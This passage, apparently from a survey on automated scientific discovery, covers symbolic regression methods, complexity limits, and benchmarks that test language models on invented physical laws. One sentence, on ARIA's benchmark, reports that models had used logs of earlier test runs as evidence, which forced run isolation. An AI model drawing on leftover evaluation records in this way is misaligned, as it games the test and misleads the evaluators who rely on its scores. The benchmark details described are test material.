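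AI-Hilbert can drop axioms while searching for a law. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it the five correct axioms for Kepler's law and an incorrect sixth that omitted the mass of the lighter body. It could use at most five, and data on four pairs of stars were enough for it to leave out the incorrect one and derive the law. In a similar test with the clocks, it kept the relativistic axiom and discarded the Newtonian one.

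In all these tests, the researchers supplied both the right axiom and the wrong one, whereas Einstein first had to come up with the right one. Choosing between two axioms takes only one bit of information, so a few measurements were enough.

AI-Noether, which Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, introduced, looks for axioms that are missing. It starts from an incomplete theory and a law that the theory can't explain. In their small example, the theory contains the single equation x² = ay², and an analysis of data has produced the law b²x² = az². Nobody has measured y. Multiplying the first equation by b² and comparing it with the second gives

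a(z² − b²y²) = 0.

This product is zero only if a = 0, z = by or z = −by. Adding any one of these equations to the theory is enough to explain the law. AI-Noether does the same for larger systems of polynomial equations. It splits their solutions into parts that can't be split further and tests the equations that define each part.

When the researchers removed one axiom at a time from nine physical theories, the program recovered the missing axiom in 53 of 55 cases. In one case, it reconstructed the law of gravity from Kepler's third law and the four other axioms, although none of the measured quantities was a force. With two or three axioms missing, it succeeded in 37 of 100 cases. Sometimes it returned a combination of the missing axioms, because a single law may not contain enough information to separate them.

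These results show that one new law can substitute for a missing principle when the rest of the theory is right, but not that the recovered principle is true. In the small example, z = by and z = −by explain the law equally well, and only further knowledge or a measurement of y could decide between them. The method also needs an exact law to start from, so someone must first collect the data behind that law.

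A theory can also be right for one situation and incomplete for another. In a second test of AI-Descartes, with isobutane on a different material, the formula that the prover could derive from the simpler version of Langmuir's theory was off by as much as 51%. Another formula fitted the data to within 10% and was equivalent to a version of the theory for surfaces with two kinds of sites, but the prover ran out of time before confirming this. Requiring a proof from the simpler version would have meant keeping the much less accurate formula.

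### Learning a rule from a few examples

People often infer a rule from very few examples by relying on prior knowledge in the same way. The English plural has an "s" sound in "cats" and "cups" but a "z" sound in "dogs" and "pens". A learner who knows only the letters could list "s" after t and p and "z" after g and n, which fits all four words but doesn't cover "books". A learner who distinguishes voiced sounds, in which the vocal cords vibrate, from voiceless ones can state a short rule that the ending matches the voicing of the sound before it. This rule gives the right ending for "books" and for most words the learner has never heard.

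Kevin Ellis, Adam Albright and colleagues automated this type of inference in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (2022). Their system treats a grammar as a short program that builds words from stems, endings and rules for changing sounds. It searches for a program that is probable under the prior and reproduces the given words. They tested it on 70 small data sets from 58 languages. It produced grammars that people can read, and some were close to those linguists had proposed.

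Part of the prior came from linguists, who had spent decades working out which features of sounds matter and what form the rules take. The system learned another part, the kinds of rules that are common across languages, by analysing all 70 data sets together. If half of the languages seen so far have a certain rule, it takes about one bit to say that the next one does too, whereas describing the rule from scratch might take 20. The system then needs fewer examples from the new language, but it estimated the figure of one half from words in the earlier languages.

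The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a test introduced in 2019, to keep such learned knowledge from deciding the result. Each task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Infinitely many rules fit three pairs, so the solver has to find the one the designer intended. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge this requires to things that nearly all people share, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

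In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% on this version within the test's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the public set of practice tasks, in addition to the vast amount of text that such models learn from. The three pairs in a new task were therefore a tiny part of the data behind its answers. The model could still apply what it had learned to tasks it hadn't seen, and extra search during the test improved its score. The score doesn't measure how few examples a reasoner without that training would need.

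### Who paid for the prior

Given all five axioms, AI-Hilbert derived Kepler's third law without any orbital data. But one of those axioms was Newton's law of gravity, and Newton had used Kepler's third law as evidence for it. The program therefore relied indirectly on data that astronomers had collected centuries earlier.

Prior knowledge reduces the new data needed for later problems. The same law of gravity applies to pairs of stars and to planets around other stars, so astronomers don't have to rediscover it for each new system. The more problems a theory covers, the less data it took per problem to discover. The same is true of a prior learned from many languages or many puzzles, provided the next problem resembles the earlier ones.

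Mercury's orbit was too different from the earlier problems, and nobody could have known this from the success with Neptune. It is therefore easiest to see how much data a prior saves by testing it on problems whose answers could not have contributed to it. Such tests are hard to arrange for a language model, which may be recalling a published formula when it appears to discover one.

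## How programs search for equations, and what they have found in real data

Traditional symbolic regression programs store no published laws, so they can't retrieve a formula from memory. They have only the data, a list of permitted operations and a rule for scoring formulas. Researchers can therefore use them to study the search for a law separately from prior knowledge.

The program usually stores a formula as a tree. A pendulum of length L (in metres) has a period T (in seconds) of about 2.01 × √L. With the constant left open, that is c × √L:

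```
  ×
 / \
c   √
    |
    L
```

Variables and constants are at the ends of the tree's branches, and the program works upwards from them to calculate T. Trees are convenient because replacing one branch with another always gives a valid formula, while swapping random pieces of a written formula usually doesn't.

### A small search by hand

Suppose an observer times a pendulum at lengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 metres and gets periods of 1.00, 1.43, 2.00 and 2.85 seconds, each with an error of about 0.02 seconds. To find an equation that fits these measurements, a program may use addition, multiplication, square roots and one constant.

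Before it can score a candidate, it has to find the best value of c. For c × √L, the value with the smallest squared error is

c = (sum of √L × T) ÷ (sum of L) = 7.54 ÷ 3.75 = 2.01.

| Formula | Best c | Typical error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| c × L | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| c + L | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| c + √L | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| c × √L | 2.01 | 0.008 |

Suppose the search starts with the first three formulas and changes one thing at a time. By far the best of the three is c + L. But turning its L into √L raises the error to 0.35 seconds, and turning its plus sign into a multiplication sign raises it to 0.51. A program that kept only its best formula and accepted only improvements would be stuck there. The right formula is one step away from c × L, so a program that also kept its second-best candidate would find it immediately. (Checking units would help too, since c + L adds metres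 to seconds.)

The program also has to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Given the 0.02-second error, c × √L fits the readings 43 nats better than c + L. This far outweighs the penalty for including the square root sign, which is about 3 nats if there are 20 symbols to choose from. A cubic polynomial with four constants would pass exactly through all four readings, but it fits only 0.3 nats better than c × √L, much less than the added penalty for its extra symbols and constants.

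In a formula like sin(cL), no simple calculation gives the best c. The program has to start from a guess and improve it in small steps, which can end at a poor value. It repeats this for every candidate formula. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Physics Learner*, list the computation this repeated fitting requires among the weaknesses of their program.

### How the main programs propose formulas

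The best-known search methods date from before 2025, so the results in this part are historical. The oldest widely used method imitates evolution. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) describes a program that creates a population of random formula trees, then repeatedly replaces and recombines their branches, scores the results, and keeps the better ones, with some randomness in the selection. PySR runs several such populations side by side, occasionally exchanges formulas between them, and alternates between changing formulas, simplifying them and refitting their constants. Some newer systems use a language model to propose the changes.

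In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used evolutionary search on motion-tracking data from real oscillators and pendulums to search for quantities that stay constant during the motion, such as energy. A formula like "3" also stays constant, so they required each candidate to predict correctly how the measured variables change relative to one another. Finding the law for a double pendulum, which swings chaotically, took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processors, but only seven or eight hours when they seeded the search with terms from simpler systems.

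Sun and colleagues' program, the Symbolic Physics Learner, builds a tree one piece at a time. It completes partial formulas at random and returns more often to those that have led to good scores. The score is

0.99ⁿ ÷ (1 + typical error),

where n is the number of steps needed to build the formula. Ten extra steps lower the score about as much as raising the typical error from zero to 0.1. That trade-off depends on the units, because switching from seconds to milliseconds makes every error a thousand times larger. Sun and colleagues also used 0.9999 instead of 0.99 in some tests and removed the penalty altogether in another. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo criticise such choices as heuristic and use description length instead.

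SINDy, which Steven Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't build trees. The user supplies a library of terms, such as x, y, x² and xy, and the program assumes that the rate of change of each variable is a weighted sum of them:

1. Estimate the rates of change from the data.
2. Find the weights that fit best.
3. Set every weight below a threshold to zero.
4. Refit the remaining weights, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

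This method is fast because it doesn't try combinations of terms one by one. But it can't find a law whose terms are missing from the library, and estimating rates of change magnifies noise. If each position is off by a millimetre and readings come every hundredth of a second, subtracting neighbouring positions gives a speed off by about 14 centimetres per second.

Sun and colleagues tested several programs on data with 5% noise from the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations. The true equation for one variable was −10x + 10y, but SINDy returned −9.18x + 9.17y − 0.46. It also got the sign of a term wrong in another equation. The team's own program found the right terms in all three equations.

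A variant of SINDy for scarce, noisy data repeats the fit on many random samples of the readings and keeps the terms that appear in most of the fits. It can also leave random terms out of the library for each fit. A term that appears only because of a few misleading readings will usually disappear when those readings are left out. Urban Fasel and colleagues reported in 2022 that this ensemble method recovered equations at more than twice the noise level of earlier work.

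AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, tries to break a problem into smaller ones. To find the force between two masses, for instance, it can train a neural network on the data and use it to predict the force at unmeasured positions. If the predictions depend only on the masses' relative position, three coordinates can replace six. If the effects of mass and position multiply, the program can search for each part separately. By the earlier count for formulas with one variable, two searches for five-operation formulas cover 5.6 million candidates, while a single search for their product, which has eleven operations, would cover about 10¹⁵.

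In 2020, AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a set taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for a commercial program developed from Schmidt and Lipson's. The data were computer-generated. AI Feynman often needed only about ten data points for equations it could find without its neural network, but training the network took far more.

The Bayesian machine scientist, the program behind Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's results, samples many formulas instead of looking only for the best one. At each step it proposes a random change to the current tree. Apart from a correction for how often it proposes each change, it always accepts a change that shortens the description, and accepts one that lengthens it by Δ nats with probability e^(−Δ). Over a long run, it therefore visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability. In the pendulum example, changing c + L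 to c × L lengthens the description by about 7 nats if the size of the errors is unknown. The program would accept that change about once in 900 tries, and could then go on to c × √L.

Its prior reflects how often each operation occurs in a collection of real formulas. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested the program on the line y = 4.1x − 2.3, with 10 to 1,000 points and noise from 0.05 to 50. It generally found the line, though at high noise it sometimes chose a formula that was too simple. PySR found the line at low noise, but at high noise it returned formulas that were far too complicated, as it had for the constant.

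### How recovery falls with noise and scarce data

The standard test suite, SRBench, dates from 2021. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), it contains 130 problems with a known equation, most of them from Feynman's lectures, and 122 without. A program's formula counts as a solution if, after rounding and simplification, it differs from the true one by at most an added constant or a constant factor. The noise levels are 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 times the typical size of the quantity to be predicted.

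Results from two recent programs give very different impressions of how much this noise matters. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) reports how often its program, which looks for exact laws, found the true formula. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports how often its program's formula explained more than 99.9% of the variation in new data.

| Noise | True formula found (Vitrify Exact Learning) | Nearly perfect fit (MorphingNet) |
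|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 97.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 76.5% |

Both columns are for the Feynman problems. Across all 130 problems with known equations, MorphingNet's formulas for noiseless data contained a median of 59 operations and 216 constants before the program tried to recover a simpler structure. These formulas predict very well but are too complicated to be considered laws. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) similarly reports a program that predicted accurately on 87.3% of an easy set of problems but found the true formula for only 8.0%.

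The near-total failure at a noise level of 0.001 happened even though the data had enough information to identify many of the true formulas. According to the calculation of the critical noise for learning a law, 100 readings can tolerate errors about as large as the signal, and these problems supply thousands of readings. *EditSR* (2026) also reports a program that found more than half of the Feynman formulas at every noise level it tested. Other programs either didn't find the true formulas or selected different ones.

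*Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) found that the recovery rates of PySR and another evolutionary program fell to nearly 0% once the data contained noise. It suggests that they fit the noise because they rely too heavily on the fitting error. Results also depend on how a program chooses among its finished candidate equations. At a noise level of 0.1, MorphingNet fit 70.1% of all 130 problems nearly perfectly with a selection rule that allows for noise, but only 33.2% with a plain one.

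Longer formulas and irrelevant variables also make recovery harder. In *ERBench* (2026), PySR recovered about 30% of the equations overall. On the Feynman problems, it was nearly perfect for formulas with one to three operations, and its recovery rate rose steadily with more data. In *MOSAIC-SR*, adding irrelevant variables cut PySR's recovery on the easy problems from 60% to 20%. These figures come from different problems and settings, so they don't measure the same thing. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard rules for tuning and computing resources, and a benchmark that researchers keep up to date.

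The best recent result with few data relies on a strong prior. *Func-JEPA* (2026) describes a neural network, trained in advance on families of functions, that recovers a formula from 64 points. It found the exact formula for 76% of 50 test functions without noise and 62% with 1% noise, while no other method exceeded 6%. The test functions came from the same families as the training functions, and their constants were fractions, the form in which the program returns constants. According to the paper, this accounts for part of the advantage.

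An older experiment by Sun and colleagues tested 16 combinations of noise level and amount of data. They used the formula 0.3x³ + 0.5x² + 2x, with x between −10 and 10, and ran two programs 100 times at each combination. Their own program recovered the formula more often than a simple evolutionary one at every combination.

One can calculate when even a perfect search would fail on this formula. The values have a typical size of 126, so 10% noise means errors of about 12.6. If a rival formula leaves out the term 2x, a slightly larger coefficient for x³ makes up for most of the loss, and the remaining difference is typically about 4.6. Each reading then gives

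4.6² ÷ (2 × 12.6²) = 0.067 nats

in favour of the true formula. Twenty readings give 1.3 nats, too little to pay for the four symbols in "+ 2 × x", which cost about 12. It takes nearly 180 readings to break even. With 1% noise, each reading gives 6.7 nats, so two readings' worth of evidence would be enough, though fixing the three constants takes at least three readings.

### Computation as a limit of its own

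A computer that scored ten billion formulas a second would need about an hour to score the 36 trillion formulas with ten operations, and more than 2,000 years to score those with fifteen. Each additional operation multiplies the number of formulas by about 28, so a computer a thousand times faster could search formulas only about two operations longer in the same time.

That is for a search that tries everything, but Virgolin and Pissis showed that no shortcut is likely to work in every case. Suppose the only observation is x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 43, and the only operation is addition. Finding a formula that fits means making 43 by adding sixes, nines and twenties. You can make 44 this way, as 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6, but you can't make 43. This type of puzzle is NP-complete. If some method could solve every instance in a time that grows only as a power of the puzzle's length, thousands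 of other problems whose solutions are easy to check could be solved that quickly too. Symbolic regression includes these puzzles, so it is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as they are.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof covers only sums, not formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). The theorem still holds, because a problem that includes a hard special case is itself hard. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard the search is when a particular, richer set of operations is always available. Song and colleagues offer a proof for this case, but it mainly shows how to turn symbolic regression into a known hard problem about graphs, whereas a proof of hardness has to turn a known hard problem into symbolic regression.

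A larger limitation is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. For numbers up to a million, a computer can solve the addition puzzle very quickly by working upwards and marking which totals are reachable. With a single observation, it becomes hard only when the numbers have many digits. (With many variables and many observations, such puzzles can be hard even for small numbers.)

Researchers who wanted more precise bounds often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that takes less than exponential time for large enough inputs, which refutes the hypothesis.

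Bounds on the search for equations have lost their support if they relied on the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this doesn't make them false. The new algorithm does not improve on existing methods for Subset Sum, a close relative of the puzzle in Virgolin and Pissis's proof. Symbolic regression is still NP-hard because that proof did not use the hypothesis.

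The refutation changes nothing in practice for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems. Programs often do well on the cases that come up in practice, however hard the worst case is, and Fortnow also writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that few remaining real-world problems need a fast method for all NP problems.

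### Conclusions that take many steps to reach

The essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, applies this kind of limit to Yudkowsky's falling apple. The author is willing to suppose that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity, but doubts that any superintelligence could extract it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reasoner has to build a conclusion step by step, and there is some minimum number of steps.
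2. A reasoner that seems to skip steps is reusing the results of earlier ones.
3. Those results, whether learned or built in, had to come from somewhere.

A reasoner that starts with no knowledge therefore can't become very capable quickly, and the author expects its training to need a lot of data as well as time. The essay illustrates the difference between having information and extracting it with a map of a few hundred cities. The map contains the shortest route through them, but finding that route by trying every order would take longer than the age of the universe. The author admits the comparison is loose. Nobody has defined "discover gravity" as a precise problem, and it might take fairly few steps.

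Experiments with symbolic regression support the claim about reuse. Sun and colleagues' program saves successful pieces of formulas and uses them as building blocks. It recovered x⁴ + x³ + x² + x in every run with this feature and in none without it. Schmidt and Lipson's search for the law of the double pendulum was also several times faster when it reused terms from simpler systems.

But Sun and colleagues' program found its building blocks by searching the same data, which took computation but no new observations. The argument about steps therefore supports the claim that learning takes time, but not that it takes more data. A commenter made a similar point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and suggested that one needs either a lot of data or a lot of computation. AlphaZero could generate its own data because it knew the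 rules exactly. Someone looking for an unknown law of nature can simulate the consequences of each candidate law, but not what nature will do.

Showing that a minimum number of steps exists also doesn't show how large it is. Another commenter noted that computers can multiply only so fast, yet the ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, would beat all of humanity at it. A third suggested that a superintelligence could consider millions of hypotheses at once and act on a weighted mixture of them. The author replied that it would first have to construct each one. Constructing a thousand times as many formulas extends a search to formulas with only about two more operations, so the reply is a strong objection to a blind search, but a much weaker one to a search that breaks the problem into parts.

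### Falling balls, planets and dust

Most of the tests above used data generated by a computer from a known formula. Sun and colleagues also tested the program on real data from 11 balls other researchers dropped from a bridge. The program received 60 height measurements per ball, from the first two seconds of the fall, and had to predict the rest. It did better than three standard formulas for 9 of the 11 balls.

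It didn't find a law of falling bodies, however. Each ball got a different formula. The volleyball's was 48.07 − 3.78t², while the golf ball's included the logarithm of a hyperbolic cosine. The formula for the bowling ball made by far the most accurate predictions of the 11, but one of its terms was

0.0000414 × e^(20.7t²) × e^(−12.5t³).

With the unrounded constants, this term adds a bump of about 20 centimetres around 1.1 seconds after the ball's release and almost disappears by two seconds, so it is very unlikely to describe a real physical effect. Such a term would have been much harder to justify if the search had required one formula to fit all 11 balls, with only a few constants differing between them.

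In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues fitted a single law to many bodies at once. They used 30 years of positions for about 30 bodies, made up of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data had more than one position a day for each body, so there were more than 300,000 positions. A neural network first learned a mass for each body and the forces between pairs of bodies that would account for the motion. Symbolic regression, using PySR, then searched for a formula that matched those forces and found Newton's law of gravity.

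The researchers had built a good deal of physics into the network, including the assumptions that the laws are the same in all places and directions, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that the forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

Answering that question takes far less data than the network received. If gravity weakened as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r², the ratio between Neptune's and Mercury's orbital periods would be 24% larger, so timing the two orbits to within 1% would tell the laws apart. The network needed more data because it had to learn a whole curve and all the masses without being given a formula.

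The positions also came from a model rather than directly from observations. NASA's Horizons system calculates orbits by fitting a detailed model of gravity to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. Fitting the known law had therefore already removed most of the noise and filled in the gaps. The experiment shows that the method can recover a law from clean trajectories, which is an easier task than Kepler's.

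In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), Wentao Yu and colleagues applied a related method to a system whose forces were not fully known. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it, like those found in planetary rings. The researchers filmed a small group of plastic particles in a vacuum chamber and reconstructed their paths in three dimensions. Even a short film of a few particles contains a lot of data. A thousand frames of 15 particles, for example, give 45,000 components of acceleration.

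Yu and colleagues built the general form of the answer into their model so that it could learn from a small data set. The model had separate parts for the forces between particles, the forces from the surroundings and the drag of the gas. It also included the symmetries of the chamber and let each particle have its own size. Unlike Lemos and colleagues, they didn't assume Newton's third law, which would have forced the model to treat the forces between two particles as equal and opposite. Ions streaming past one particle disturb the plasma around the next, so a particle can attract another that repels it.

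The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' accelerations. The researchers calculated the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. They also found that two common assumptions were wrong. A particle's charge was not simply proportional to its radius, and the distance over which the plasma screens that charge depended on the particle's size as well as on the plasma. The researchers used neural networks to learn the forces and then fitted physical formulas to them, so the structure of the law came from the researchers rather than from a search program.

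## How well language models find the laws of invented worlds

Unlike a symbolic regression program, a language model given a few readings of a falling stone may output s = 5t² only because textbooks in its training data contain the law.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models could recall a formula without seeing any data. They described each problem's variables, with units and typical ranges, and asked for the standard formula. A model passed a problem if at least three of its five answers had the right structure. OpenAI's GPT-6 passed on 76% of the physics equations that the AI Feynman program had recovered from data. A high score on those equations is therefore weak evidence that a language model can infer laws from data.

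Most newer tests alter known laws or invent whole worlds, so that a remembered formula gives the wrong answer. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge the model gets. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, withholds the details of its five virtual worlds to keep them out of training data. ARIA also had to isolate its test runs from one another, because models had used the logs of earlier runs as evidence.

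### From the first query to a submitted law

SciLaws-Bench, a collection of tests by Huang and colleagues, includes simulators that each obey a hidden law. To build one, the researchers take a published formula, change its structure, fit the constants to real data and add realistic errors. An agent (a language model that acts in steps) gets the names and ranges of the variables but has to ask for readings.

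In one of these tests, GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-6, had to find the law relating a crystal's refractive index n, a measure of how strongly the crystal bends light, to the light's wavelength λ. Fourteen crystals obeyed the same law with different constants.

1. The agent's first query asked for 18 readings from four crystals, at wavelengths from 0.4 to 4 micrometres. For one crystal, n was 1.5250 at 1 micrometre and 1.5115 at 2.
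2. Over five more rounds of queries, it collected 158 readings from all 14 crystals.
3. Between queries, it wrote code to fit standard formulas to each crystal. Sums of powers of 1/λ² did worse than n² = A + B/(λ² − C).
4. It then added a term for long wavelengths, Dλ². The largest error fell to about 0.0001, the best of all the formulas it had tried.
5. It submitted n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ², which was exactly the hidden law.

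Another language model compared the submission with the hidden law and gave it the full score of 1. The lower scores are 0.75 for the published formula plus most of the added terms, 0.5 for the published formula alone, 0.25 for the right variables or trend, and 0 for anything else.

The same agent did worse on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. It requested three readings for each of 20 dates in its first query, then made six more queries. It fitted both an exponential curve, which was the form of the hidden law, and a quadratic one, but it submitted the quadratic and scored 0.25.

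That choice was less careless than the score suggests. The submitted quadratic rises by 113 parts per million between 1958 and 2026, but the closest exponential typically differs from it by only about 0.45 parts per million. Both curves have three constants, so neither is much simpler. With an error of 2 parts per million, each reading would give 0.025 nats of evidence for the right curve, so reaching 5 nats would take about 200 readings.

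### Altered textbook laws

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started with 12 textbook laws and changed their exponents or operations in one or more steps. For gravity, one such series is:

| Version | Law |
|---|---|
| Original | F = Gm₁m₂/r² |
| Easy | F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |

The constant G′ has whatever units make the equation consistent. An agent that doesn't know those units can't use them to narrow down the exponents, although one can use units this way for Kepler's third law.

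The 108 altered laws each appear in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. In the other two, it measures something that depends on the law indirectly. For example, to find how the speed of sound depends on the gas, it measures the time an echo takes to return from a wall. It knows that this time is twice the distance divided by the speed. The most complex setting has more such steps between the law and the measurement.

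An agent may run ten rounds of experiments with up to 20 readings each. The readings in the main tests are exact, so 200 is far more than these laws require. In the easy version, doubling the distance reduces the force by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so two readings are enough to find the exponent. In the hard version, if one mass stays at 1 while the other doubles from 1 to 2 and then to 4, the force grows by a factor of 2.25 and then 2.78. If the force were proportional to a power of that mass, the two factors would be equal, so three readings are enough to rule that out. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a model plans, calculates and thinks of formulas, rather than how well it copes with scarce data.

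| Model | Easy law, simplest setting | Hard law, simplest setting | Hard law, most complex setting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% | 60.4% | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The percentages are for finding the right structure, regardless of the constants. These models date from 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. Even then, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate stage of reasoning, although both had the same limits on experiments.

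Giving the agents a tool for running code helped the weaker models but slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. GPT-5's score fell from 75.9% to 73.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that when strong models can use code to fit formulas to the data, they start refining the first decent formula too early, but they call their evidence only suggestive.

They also added noise to the readings given to GPT-5-mini. A noise level of 0.0001 reduced its accuracy by 12–16%, and accuracy kept falling as they raised the noise to 0.1, but the error of its predictions hardly changed. If 0.0001 is the size of the noise relative to the signal, a single reading can still carry up to 13 bits, so the agent wasn't short of information. Accuracy probably fell because the agent could no longer confirm a formula by checking that every digit matched. Even with slight noise,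 no formula matches exactly, so the agent has to weigh small misfits against the formula's complexity. The symbolic regression programs that failed at a noise level of 0.001 had similar trouble.

### Worlds with hidden parts

An agent on NewtonBench knows which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that help. Its 22 small worlds contain moving particles that follow different laws from ours. Some worlds have invisible particles or extra dimensions, and in one the force periodically changes direction.

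In each round, the agent places test particles, chooses their starting speeds and charges, and decides when to observe them. The simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. At the end, the agent submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variation in their paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model marks the explanation using criteria written by people.

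| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Best of the other nine models | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The best model thus passed half of the worlds only when given five attempts at each. Someone using it to study a real system wouldn't know which of the five answers was right, so the figure for one attempt is a better guide to how useful the model is.

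Even the strongest models failed on the worlds with hidden particles, several kinds of particle or extra dimensions. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to insufficient experiments. In one case, an agent missed that the force changed over time because it had observed the particles at too few moments. More readings at those same moments wouldn't have revealed the change.

To find out whether the agents chose their experiments well, the researchers repeated the tests with randomly placed particles. The agents still saw the resulting paths and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, and the advantage was larger for Claude. The openly available models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

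The two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, also used additional rounds differently. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations and more accurate predictions with two, four or eight rounds. Its explanations and pass rate stopped improving significantly after four rounds, while Claude kept improving and gave the better explanations at 16. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error overall, and Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and adjust the constants. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 ran at a medium reasoning setting and Claude at a high one.

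Noise did less harm here than on NewtonBench. In a world with 26 particles, Claude's explanations remained good even at 50% noise, because it noticed the noise and planned experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with only two particles, its explanations became far worse above 20% noise. An agent can average over many particles to reduce noise. The criteria also give credit for the right idea even if an exponent is slightly off, whereas NewtonBench fails any formula with the wrong exponent, however well it predicts, and so is much more sensitive to noise.

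### Separating memory from inference

Even when a law has been altered, an agent can benefit from memory by recalling the original and looking for the change. Researchers can use SciLaws-Bench to measure how much this helps. It covers 118 problems in six disciplines, drawn from 381 papers. Huang and colleagues tested 14 models on it, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

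They first repeated the memory test on the best published formula for each problem. All 14 models could recall 11 of these formulas, and none could recall 46. For each of the other 61, only some models could. Then the agents investigated the simulators, whose hidden laws extend or modify published formulas.

| Average over the 14 models | Formulas all models recalled | Formulas no model recalled |
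|---|---|---|
| Recovered at least the published formula | 92% | 61% |
| Recovered the complete hidden law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Memory helped the models find the published part of a law but made almost no difference to whether they found the complete law. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models found the published formula, but none found what the researchers had added to it.

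GPT-6 did far better than the average, completely recovering 42% of the hidden laws and 39% of those for which no model had recalled the published formula. The small difference is good evidence that it inferred much of the structure from its own queries. Its average structure score was 72 out of 100, compared with 58 for GPT-5.5. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain all of that improvement.

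These figures still don't rule out memory. The researchers asked for the most commonly cited formula, so a model that wrote down a different one might still recognise the right one from the data. They also tested recall only of the published formula, though the altered one can be familiar too. In one problem, they added a term that seismologists already use for the gradual absorption of earthquake waves. The formula that GPT-5.5 found for the 14 crystals is also standard in optics for crystals such as beta barium borate, so the model may have earned full marks there more by recognising the formula than by inventing it.

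A failure also doesn't show that an agent reasoned badly. The researchers chose hidden laws that were plausible, simple and fit the source data adequately, but didn't select them for how easily an experiment could detect the added part. They limited the noise to about a tenth of the readings' variance, which still allows errors a third as large as the signal. If an added term shifts the readings by only a tenth of such an error, it takes about 900 readings to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the hidden law. To know whether any reasoner could have told the hidden and published formulas apart in a problem like Beer–Lambert, one would have to compare them on data from the allowed number of queries.

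### Good fits, valid laws and the choice between them

The other half of SciLaws-Bench uses real data and has no hidden law. The agent gets a fixed data set and tries to predict held-out observations better than the best published formula. A score of 50 means a tie. GPT-6 averaged 51, so it roughly matched the published formulas. It beat them on 59% of the problems where no model could recall the formula, but on only 36% of those where every model could, possibly because little-known formulas are easier to improve on.

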